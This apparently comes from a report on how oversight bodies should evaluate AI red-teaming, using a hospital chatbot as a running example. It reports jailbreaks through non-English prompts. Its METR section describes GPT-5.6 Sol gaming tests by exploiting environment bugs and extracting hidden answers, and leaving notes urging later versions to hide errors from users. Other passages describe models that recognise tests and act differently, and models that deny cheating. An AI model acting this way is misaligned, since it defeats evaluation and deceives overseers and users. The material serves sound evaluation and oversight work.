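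For an AI attacker, the body should ask who wrote its instructions, which model it is, how many attempts it made, and who read the results. An attacker that is weak in Khmer will probably miss what the Singapore testers found. If the developer uses its own model to attack its own chatbot, the two may share blind spots. Mulla and colleagues sensibly suggest that people come up with strategies and programs carry them out thoroughly. For example, a patient could write ten questions about rationing insulin, and an AI attacker could try a thousand variations.

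### Public red-teaming events

Some organisers have recruited testers from the public. The largest early event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, the organisers' summary, reports 2,244 participants. They exchanged 164,208 messages with chatbots while working on 21 challenges, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. The participants included 220 community college students and other people from organisations that rarely get an early say in new technology.

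Participants in the DEF CON 31 generative AI red team challenge had 50 minutes each. The 2,244 people made 2,702 submissions, an average of just over one each. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a man from Oklahoma who tested how students there could use chatbots to navigate the state's disputes over teaching history, a test that a company team might never have thought of. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses* reports that the eight chatbots rarely broke their own rules but readily made false statements. The organisers published their findings in a 2024 transparency report, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints its summary.

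A second DEF CON event, in August 2024, had a more direct effect. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They could win cash by showing that the model's documentation should disclose something it had left out. Staff from OLMo's safety programme decided which findings qualified, so the hackers could get the documentation changed only if the developer agreed.

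In September and October 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). A linked public red-teaming event was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel assistant to state falsehoods and a television guide to reveal spoilers. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information (NIST, 2025).

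Five organisations submitted seven apps to a NIST pilot, according to the abstract by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. NIST's annotators labelled 508 conversations from the pilot's red-teaming, scripted tests and ordinary use. In the calibrated set of labels, the annotators found that an app had broken its rules in 49 cases and kept them in 218. NIST mainly used the results to try out a new way of scoring AI apps.

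The organisers then chose testers from the pilot's 30 highest scorers for a two-day exercise at CAMLIS, a security conference in Virginia, in October 2024. About 40 people took part and found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Meta's Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The government never published the report the testers wrote, as a participant confirmed in a blog post titled *unofficial publication* (2025). People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

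Singapore's first multilingual challenge, in November and December 2024, gave testers more influence over the targets. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* describes 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, plus more than 300 people online. Before the event, the experts listed the three kinds of bias that mattered most in each country. India's team added caste, and South Korea's added physical appearance.

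The experts then acted as ordinary users of four models, including Claude and Llama, and collected 1,335 biased replies, 86% of them after just one message. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked well at drawing out bias. Prompts in regional languages produced 69% of the biased replies, although IMDA notes that this partly reflects the testers' language skills. IMDA planned to turn the data into benchmarks, which would let other developers reuse the findings.

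### Consulted without a say

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that the main weakness of public red-teaming events is that taking part gives people no power over what happens next. Drawing on interviews with 26 people and observation of three events, it concludes that the public gets to evaluate finished systems but has no direct part in shaping those still in development. It also asks whether organisers see the public as something to protect or as a resource to use. An earlier essay by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (2023), argues that people should be involved at every stage, including the decision on whether a technology is needed at all.

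Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research showing that developers often consult users or advocacy groups without giving them any power over decisions. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that because red-teaming can't guarantee safety, it partly serves to make companies' safety claims acceptable. They also argue that it falls short on diversity and participation.

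The events support much of this criticism. At CAMLIS, testers wrote a report but could not get it published. In Singapore, participants helped define bias in 2024 but received ready-made puzzles in 2026. The reason for the change was that people disagree about what counts as bias, whereas a leaked code is recognizable in any culture.

Organisers can fairly reply that someone with 50 minutes at a convention can't redesign a chatbot, and Singh and colleagues accept that these events teach the public how AI fails. But a patient who spends 20 hours testing the hospital's chatbot should have more influence than a convention visitor. The oversight body can require that patients on the team help set targets and scoring rules before testing starts, get a written answer to each serious finding, and be allowed to attach their own comments to the final report. Without those rights, the developer can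 advertise "patient involvement" and ignore what the patients found.

### Checking a proposed team

The simplest check is to set the team's skills against the target list. For the hospital, part of the table might look like this.

| Target | Who could test it | Who the developer proposed | What the body asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | A pharmacist and a skilled attacker | Both | Nothing more |
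| Unsafe advice on making medicine last | People who have rationed medicine, and a diabetes nurse | An engineer with a list of questions | Two patients and a nurse |
| Emergency not recognised, in Spanish | An emergency nurse who works in Spanish | An English-speaking nurse with translation software | A Spanish-speaking nurse |
| Another patient's records revealed | A security tester with a copy of the appointments system | Two of the developer's staff | An outsider to work alongside them |
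| Encouragement of self-harm, under-18s | A clinician who treats teenagers | An AI attacker | A clinician to write its instructions and read the replies |

Each entry should also list the person's hours, because a nurse who only joins one conference call hasn't tested anything. If the evaluator can't find a suitable person for a target, the final report should list that target as untested.

The body should also keep a register of conflicts of interest for every red team member. Besides the jobs, shares and fees that the evaluator discloses, the register would list earlier red-teaming for the same company and, for an AI attacker, the company that made the model. A conflict need not exclude someone from the team, since a former employee might be the best person to attack the appointments database, but that person shouldn't decide whether the attack succeeded.

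Every recruitment method skews the team. Anthropic's crowdworkers were more likely to have a degree than Americans in general, judging by the minority who answered its survey. Singapore's 2026 testers came through partner institutes that nominated five people each, which probably favoured people those institutes already knew. The CAMLIS organisers picked high scorers from the earlier contest, which works well for finding skilled attackers but poorly for finding people who know what patients ask.

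The body could combine an open call with nominations from patient groups, and require some newcomers in every round. It should also limit the share of hours any one person works, so that a few enthusiasts don't decide what the whole team looks at.

A developer will want to reject some red team members, sometimes with good reason. It shouldn't have to show an unreleased model to a competitor's engineer or to someone who has leaked secrets before. But if it can reject people without giving reasons, as OpenAI may be able to do with some members of its assessors' teams, it can keep out anyone likely to find something embarrassing.

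The contract should list the grounds on which a developer may object to a red team member, such as a documented security risk or conflict of interest, and set a deadline of perhaps five working days for objections. The oversight body would decide each case, and the replacement would need the same skill or experience as the person rejected. Otherwise a developer could get a patient advocate replaced with another engineer. Repeated objections to people from one group are a warning sign, even if each objection looks reasonable.

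### Paying and protecting testers

Testers who try to draw out cruelty or dangerous advice have to read it when they succeed. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of their own distress rose from just before to just after the 45-minute task. The average rise was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is a large effect. Participants also thought worse of their group's standing afterwards, though their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Even a participant whose attacks all failed described the shame of repeatedly presenting himself as inferior to try to get the chatbot to agree.

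These results come from a study with unusually careful safeguards. The researchers warned applicants about the content and screened out seven who showed signs of trauma. People trained in counselling psychology watched for distress during the sessions. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay, and afterwards they had a break with guided breathing, a debriefing and details of free counselling. Nobody reported lasting distress. The study can't show which safeguards helped, since everyone got all of them and the researchers took the second measurement before the break. An oversight body should still treat them as a minimum.

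Screening can exclude the people a harm has hurt most. For the hospital's self-harm tests, people with recent experience of self-harm could help choose the targets and suggest how a teenager might phrase a question, without reading hundreds of replies. An AI attacker could draw out the worst replies, and clinicians could score them in short shifts. This reduces the exposure, but someone still has to read the replies.

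Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. Anthropic's crowdworkers got between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. Hourly pay is safer for both the testers and the results. Testers paid only for successes have a reason to keep going when they are upset. *STAR* (2024) warns that open-ended red-teaming tends to cluster around familiar or easy flaws, and that rewards for easily identifiable harms make this worse. An evaluator that also wants to offer prizes could copy Singapore's 2024 scoring system, which rewarded variety and coverage of different kinds of bias as well as the number of prompts.

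### Estimating what the teams missed

If the hospital can afford two teams, comparing their findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose they attack the same version of the chatbot without talking to each other. Team A finds 30 flaws and team B finds 24, with 12 on both lists, so together they have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws.

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Here, team B found 12 of team A's 30 flaws, or 40%. If team B had the same chance of finding every flaw, its 24 flaws should be about 40% of the total. The total is therefore about 24 ÷ 0.4 = 60, and neither team found about 18 of them. *STADS* (2018) applies related methods from ecology to software testing, including to estimate how much more testing it would take to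 reach a given level of coverage.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 59, with a 95% range from about 42 to 75, so the teams may have found nearly everything or missed more than 30 flaws.

The method also assumes that the teams search independently. Two teams of engineers with similar training will try similar attacks and find many of the same flaws. Suppose they find 30 and 24 again, but 18 are on both lists. Together they have found 36 different flaws, and the formula estimates a total of 40, which would leave only four to find. If the chatbot really has 60, they have missed 24. Similar teams therefore make the testing look more complete than it is. Flaws that are easy for anyone to find have the same effect, because both teams will find them.

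The estimate can also be too high. If the evaluator tells team A to test doses and team B to test privacy, they will share few findings, and the formula will give a huge number of missing flaws. Both teams should get the same targets and the same freedom to explore. Someone also has to decide, before comparing the lists, when two findings count as the same flaw. If every rewording counts as a new flaw, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.

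The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither team could recognise. The oversight body should therefore ask for a second team with a different background from the first, and treat the estimate as a minimum when the teams are alike.

It should also read the list of flaws that only one team found. If one of those flaws could kill a patient, that is a good reason to pay for a third team, even if the formula gives a low estimate of the flaws left.

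## Reviewing what counts as a failure or a pass

Suppose a diabetes nurse and two patients have joined the hospital's red team, and one of the patients gets the chatbot to explain how to make a month's insulin last six weeks. The reply suggests smaller doses and ends with advice to see a doctor. Somebody has to decide whether that reply is a failure. If the team makes 500 attempts, somebody also has to decide how to combine the 500 verdicts into one figure, and how bad that figure must be before the hospital holds the chatbot back.

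### Judging, counting and setting the limit

A sentence such as "the model passed" does not show any of these decisions. The oversight body should separate them, because different people are qualified to make them.

Judging a reply is mostly a technical job once somebody has written down what harm means. For insulin, the rule might be that a reply fails if a patient who followed it would take less than the prescribed dose without a clinician's agreement. Such a reply would fail even if it ended by advising the patient to see a doctor. A pharmacist can apply the rule, and another can check the result.

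How failures are counted is also a technical matter, but it can greatly change the figure. Suppose the 500 attempts are 50 questions asked ten times each, and 40 replies fail. The attack success rate per attempt is 8%. If the 40 failures come from 25 questions, the chatbot failed at least once on half the questions. If they come from only four questions, it failed on 8% of the questions, but did so every time they were asked. Averaging across hazards can also mislead. A chatbot that fails 24% of the time on one hazard and never on the other 11 has an average failure rate of 2%.

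Setting the acceptable failure rate is a value judgement. If 10,000 patients a year ask about rationing insulin and 1% get a dangerous reply, that is 100 patients. A pharmacist can estimate how many of them would fall seriously ill, but she has no special authority to decide whether that harm is acceptable given the thousands who got a useful answer. The public should have a say in that decision.

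### When judges disagree

Evaluators often use software to judge replies, because a large test produces more than people can read. The software may search for refusal phrases, sort replies with a trained classifier, or use a language model to judge them. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on the judging software to determine what was harmful.

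The researchers then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 replies, which one attack method had drawn from two of Meta's Llama models. A human reader counted 4.2% of one model's replies and 5.0% of the other's as successful attacks. The automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 replies, nearly all of them harmless, and disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies the human reader had counted as successes.

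Some of the disagreement came from clear errors. One moderation tool, for example, flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. In other cases, the judges applied different definitions of harm. When one model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear, two judges flagged the story for violence and two others treated it as parody.

The success rate also depended on the cutoff. With one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% if a score of 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Two judges disagreed about which model was safer. One put the older model's rate at 4.4% and the newer one's at 1.9%, while the other put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the second judge's gap remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

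Wan and colleagues used English prompts, two fairly old models and a single human reader, the first author. They treat that reader's labels as a reference point, not as the truth. The reader could tell whether a piece of code would work but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. An engineer reading advice about insulin has the same problem. Newer judges can still disagree. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of attacks spread over several messages, two of them gave success rates that differed by about 30% for two of the models.

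The judge that agreed most with the human reader was a language model that had to answer yes or no according to written criteria. The judges' instructions also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that writing down the criteria helps, but doing so takes almost no effort.

### Why two attack success rates often can't be compared

A developer may report that its attack success rate fell from 8% to 4% between versions. The drop means little unless both tests used comparable questions, numbers of tries, judges and definitions of success. Chouldechova and colleagues show how each of these can go wrong.

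Their clearest example is about the number of tries. Another research team compared its own attack method with an established one on a Llama model and reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for the older one. The new method got 392 replies to each harmful request and counted as a success if any of them was harmful. The older method got one reply. If each try independently works with probability p, the chance that at least one of K tries works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, at least one of 392 tries works about 98% of the time.

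Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests without any attack method to a Llama model, 50 times each, using a setting that makes replies very random. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different judge.

The questions may also be poor tests of harm. That earlier study's "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the study's ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

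Using the same judge for two systems can still bias the comparison if its error rates differ between them. Suppose two versions of the hospital's chatbot both give dangerous replies 2% of the time, and an AI judge catches 90% of these. The old version writes long, hedged answers, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its safe replies. The new version is terse, and the judge wrongly flags only 1%. The measured rates are 6.7% and 2.8%, so the developer can report that dangerous replies fell by more than half when the true rate has not changed. If a pharmacist labels a sample of replies from each version, the evaluator can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. For the old version, subtracting 5% from 6.7% and dividing by 0.85 (the 90% of dangerous replies caught minus the 5% of safe replies wrongly flagged) gives the true 2%.

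The body should therefore ask the developer to keep the old replies, because rescoring them with the new judge is much cheaper than rerunning the old test.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, and got very different answers from one set of runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on most of the software tasks in the test, then has the model attempt each task six times. It fits a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, even if the model finishes them in minutes.

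Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and the evaluation's result depended on how METR treated the cheating runs.

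| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A run in which the model cheated doesn't show that it can do the task, so counting the run as a success inflates the estimate of its ability. The run doesn't show that the model can't do the task either, so counting it as a failure may understate that ability, which is the more serious mistake when the test is meant to find dangerous abilities. Excluding these runs left METR with no data on several of its long tasks, and it had few to begin with. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

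METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's text. The conclusion may well be right, but an oversight body would want it on record that the verdict was based on the developer's figures and not on the test METR had set out to run.

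The result also depended on METR catching the cheating, because any it missed counted as success. METR flags suspicious runs with AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them. Britain's institute got a different ranking in its own cybersecurity tests, where Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs and the older GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

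Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. UK AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and called cheating wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either, according to the institute's report as quoted by CyberScoop. A judge therefore needs the full log, not just the final answer. A judge who saw only the reply would pass a hospital chatbot that found a patient's appointment by searching through other patients' records.

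*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer. Longer tasks should help measure models like Sol. But METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

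### What no failures can show

When 300 independent attempts all fail, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is 0.99%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

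If the upper limit on the success rate is 1% per try, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries could still have up to about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

| Success rate per try | Clean attempts needed to rule it out | Chance of success in 100 tries | Chance of success in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% | Almost 100% |
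| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1% | 63% |

Which column matters depends on the hazard. A patient who needs to know a dose will probably ask once or twice, so the rate per try is the useful figure. Somebody stealing patient records can let a program try all night, which makes the chance of success over many tries more relevant.

These calculations assume that every try has the same chance of getting a dangerous reply. Suppose instead that one of 100 questions always gets a dangerous reply and the other 99 never do. The average rate is still 1%, but an attacker who picks one question at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who tries all 100 questions is certain to succeed.

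Kaur (2026), who works at the research arm of a security company, explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* why a test often provides less evidence than its size suggests. Reworded versions of one question tend to get similar replies. Suppose the 300 attempts are 12 questions in 25 wordings each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between replies to the same question. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4, so the test provides about as much information as 88 independent attempts, and the upper limit on the success rate rises to roughly 3.3%. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has made only one independent attempt.

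Reports often omit the figures readers need to make such corrections. Kaur looked at nine public documents from developers and found only one result with an exact count of both failures and trials. That result, in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, was four harmful cases among 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so outsiders cannot work out how often a user would see a harmful reply.

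A clean result is also weak evidence if the team would have missed the fault. Kaur recommends testing the testers on a model known to have the problem. The hospital could give its red team a copy of the chatbot with the insulin safeguards removed. Suppose the team reports the fault in nine out of ten tests of a faulty copy, and wrongly reports it in one out of ten tests of a sound one. When that team finds nothing, the odds that the chatbot is faulty fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team instead wrongly reports the fault in 85% of its tests of sound copies, a clean result cuts the odds by only a third.

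Statistics can also be used to work out how much testing a given limit requires. Kaur considers a regulator that thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator needs about 915 clean attempts to tell a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and about 92,000 to tell 0.01% from 0.005%. The regulator has to choose the figure of 100 by judgement, because it can't be calculated.

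### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the model treats testers as it would treat patients, which several studies give reason to doubt. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made it act covertly more often, and adding such reasoning made it do so less often.

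Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in February 2026. Its researchers found internal patterns that differed between "this is a test" and "this is a conversation", and damped them. In one version of the experiment, misbehaviour in automated audits rose moderately, with the model more likely to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. In separate tests for blackmail and for deceiving users, misbehaviour stayed near zero. Anthropic concluded that the model might take part in harmful misuse more often in real use than its tests suggested. It also offered an innocent explanation, that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse.

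The wider evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which open models' written remarks that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which such remarks made a model refuse more often.

A low rate of such remarks is only weakly reassuring. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that developers typically report only the cases where a model states its suspicion. In Anthropic's blackmail test, damping nearly eliminated those statements, but a tool for interpreting the model's internal activity still found many signs of awareness. OpenAI acknowledges that test awareness limits its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra. Its report on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found more signs of awareness.

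An evaluation that finds very little misbehaviour can be a reason for suspicion. Sol's bad behaviour partly reassured METR because it was open and OpenAI caught it. METR says that if future models misbehave much less, it could become more worried that they have learned to avoid detection.

The oversight body can ask for tests that look more like ordinary use. Anthropic reran 9,000 real requests that its staff had made to its coding tool, looked for sabotage, and found none. The hospital could replay old patient questions, with names removed, and check whether the chatbot fails more often on them than on the red team's questions.

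### Fixing the criteria before testing

A developer that sees an 8% failure rate and then announces a limit of 10% has told nobody anything. The pre-evaluation plan should therefore state, before the first attempt:

- the rule for a failed reply, with a few borderline examples and the name of whoever decided them
- who or what judges the replies, including the version of any AI judge, its instructions and its cutoff
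- the number of questions, the tries per question, and whether the rate counts attempts or questions
- how to score cheating, crashes and unfinished runs
- the limit for each hazard, who chose it and why
- the lowest failure rate that the test could rule out if it found nothing.

The oversight body reviews these entries and objects where they are vague or convenient, but it doesn't choose the limit itself.

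The plan should also have a second judge check a sample of replies without seeing the original verdicts. Suppose an AI judge fails 40 of the 500 replies. A nurse then reviews those 40 and a random 100 of the 460 that passed. She confirms 30 of the failures and finds three more among the 100 passes. That suggests the AI judge missed about 14 failures among the 460, so the best estimate is 44 failures, or 8.8%. This is close to the AI judge's 8%, but the AI judge missed about a third of the 44. Checking only the 40 flagged replies would have lowered the estimate to 6% and made the chatbot look better than it is.

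The nurse's sample of passes is small, so the number of missed failures could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 39, which puts the overall failure rate between 6.6% and 13.8%. If the limit is 10%, the nurse needs to read more of the 460 passes to determine whether the chatbot has met it.

### "Insufficient evidence" as a verdict

Evaluators need a third verdict for cases like this, and some already use one. Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found no serious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. Anthropic also reported that it had failed to draw out the model's full ability in one of its own sabotage tests, which made it less confident in the results, and it had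 no other test ready.

Anthropic released the model even though Apollo's test was inconclusive. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that this result was treated as a "procedural footnote" instead of an alarm. An inconclusive test doesn't prove that a release was wrong. But if such a result has no consequences, a developer can get the benefit of a pass by giving evaluators too little time to reach a conclusion.

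The plan should state in advance which conditions would lead to a finding of "insufficient evidence". The obvious ones are that the test was too small to rule out the agreed rate, the judges disagree about whether the result is within the limit, the verdict depends on how cheating is counted, the team missed a planted fault, or the model showed clear signs of recognising the test. Sol would have met at least one of these.

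The plan should also specify what happens after this verdict. For the hospital, that might be two more weeks of testing, or a launch in which the chatbot refers every insulin question to a nurse. The developer must not describe the result as a pass. Evaluators could misuse the verdict to avoid annoying a client, so the oversight body should look closely at any evaluator that often returns it but never says what evidence would settle the question.

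For very rare harms, more testing may never be enough. Kaur suggests that the developer then say openly that clean tests can't certify the system, and state what other evidence it is relying on. For the hospital, that evidence might be a hard software limit that blocks any dose above a set amount.

### When a result expires

A test result applies to the version that the team attacked. Anthropic ran one resource-intensive check of Opus 4.6's reasoning on a version that was not quite final. It disclosed this and explained why it expected the same result from the released model. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed where GPT-6.2 Astra refuses high-risk requests after finding that the model had become easier to jailbreak. Such a change is meant to help, but refusal figures from before it no longer describe the current system.

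The report should list the events after which a result is no longer valid. For the hospital's chatbot, these would include a new underlying model, new standing instructions, a connection to another system such as the pharmacy, and the publication of an attack that the team didn't try. The result should also have an expiry date, perhaps after six months, in case nobody notices a change. This needn't mean a full retest after every change, which developers will object to because they adjust their products constantly. Rerunning a fixed set of the questions where a wrong answer could be deadliest would show whether the old result still looks right, and the evaluator would do a full retest only if the answers had changed.

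### Changing the criteria halfway

There is a good case against fixing all the criteria in advance, because criteria written before anyone has seen the chatbot's replies may fit them badly. Suppose testers find that the chatbot is always careful about doses but tells patients that insulin left in a hot car is fine to use. If the criteria cover only doses, those replies all pass, and an evaluator who sticks to the plan reports no failures for a chatbot that could put someone in hospital.

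Revising the criteria is risky because people may do it for reasons they don't admit, even to themselves. A developer that has seen 40 failures can find a reason to call ten of them harmless. An evaluator who wants a dramatic report can widen the definition of harm until the failure rate looks alarming.

A pilot round removes part of the conflict. Wan and colleagues wrote their rule for harmful replies after labelling a pilot batch and fixed it before the main labelling began. The hospital's team could do the same with 50 replies that don't count towards the final rate.

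If unplanned findings still turn up later, the evaluator should keep the original criteria for the planned result and report the new findings separately, labelled "exploratory". The hot-car replies would get their own entry, with the date, the number of attempts and a note that nobody had planned to look for them. They wouldn't change the dose failure rate, and the evaluator shouldn't use them to calculate a percentage for comparison with other chatbots, because testers probably looked for more after seeing the first one.

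The label describes how the team found the problem, not how serious it is. One reproducible reply that could kill a patient is enough to justify a fix, a delay or a referral to the regulator, regardless of the plan. But an exploratory change should never turn a failure under the original plan into a pass. If the developer thinks the original rule was too strict, it can argue for a new one in the next plan and test the chatbot against it with fresh questions.

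## Getting access inside the developer

Suppose the red team finds that the hospital's chatbot ends nearly every reply about insulin with advice to see a doctor, even when the rest of the reply is dangerous. The developer's scoring software may have rewarded that ending during training, whatever came before it. Or an employee may have noticed the problem months ago and failed to get anyone to act. Sending the chatbot more questions won't show which of these happened, so somebody has to look at the training records and talk to the staff.

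### What outside tests miss

Most outside evaluators test a model through an API, which lets their software send messages to the model and collect its replies, and they often do so shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development, during OpenAI's internal tests. Companies may also build models only for their own staff, and outside testers may never get access to them.

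Training can change a model in ways that the finished version doesn't show. Charnock and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 said it suspected a test 2% of the time at one point in its training and over 20% of the time later. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised later versions to hide errors from users. A model may later stop writing such things down and still act on them, and a tester who sees only the released version would have no reason to suspect it.

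Other risks depend on the company's practices, such as how quickly somebody responds when software flags an agent's behaviour, which evaluators can't see through an API. Companies can share some of this information remotely. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. But METR had to take many of those answers on trust.

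Embedded evaluators, who usually work in the developer's offices, can ask an engineer how the scoring software works, watch it run, and compare the written procedure with what people do. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, worked this way when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They asked OpenAI how it had compiled the data it gave them, then requested fuller records.

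Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site can be safer than working remotely, because evaluators use the company's own laptops and no passwords for sensitive systems travel over the internet. Inspectors from the European Central Bank, for example, work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. With strict enough rules, an evaluator may be less of a risk than an employee, who can often leave directly for a competitor.

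The legal risk is harder to remove, because a court may order evaluators to hand over documents they hold. A US federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. The agreement can require evaluators to warn the developer of such an order and to ask the court to keep the documents confidential, but the court may refuse.

Even an evaluator embedded with the developer of the hospital's chatbot might not find out everything. The developer probably licensed the underlying model from a larger company and may know no more than outsiders do about how that model was trained. The evaluator could examine patients' complaints, the chatbot's standing instructions and its connections to other software, but questions about the model's training would have to go to evaluators at the larger company.

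### Four levels of trust

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can support. In effect, the scale measures how much the auditor has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues described this as the peak of practice in January 2026, and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues set AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 require still less trust in the company, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is technically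 or organisationally feasible yet.

For the hospital's chatbot, an evaluator near the bottom of the scale might read the developer's summary of patients' complaints. Further up, she would search the complaints database herself and interview the people who answer complaints. At the top, she could also verify that nobody had deleted any complaints.

Embedding evaluators makes AAL-2 easier to reach but doesn't guarantee it. An evaluator who works in the developer's building but can speak only to employees the developer chooses must still trust much of what they are told. To find out how much, the oversight body can ask the evaluator to mark every conclusion that would no longer hold if the developer had lied. That list is more useful than the level number, which a company could advertise without explaining what it depended on.

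### What to agree before the assessment starts

Charnock and colleagues go through the choices that developers and evaluators have to make, with a recommendation for each.

**Scope.** At a minimum, they want evaluators to examine three parts of a developer's own use of AI: how it monitors its AI agents, how it restricts what those agents can reach, and whether its models do what the developer intends throughout training and use. They chose these because recent incidents exposed problems there and outsiders can't examine them properly through an API. Examining these areas would not uncover bad advice about insulin, so an oversight body with a wider remit should at least also examine how the developer handles reports that its product has hurt someone.

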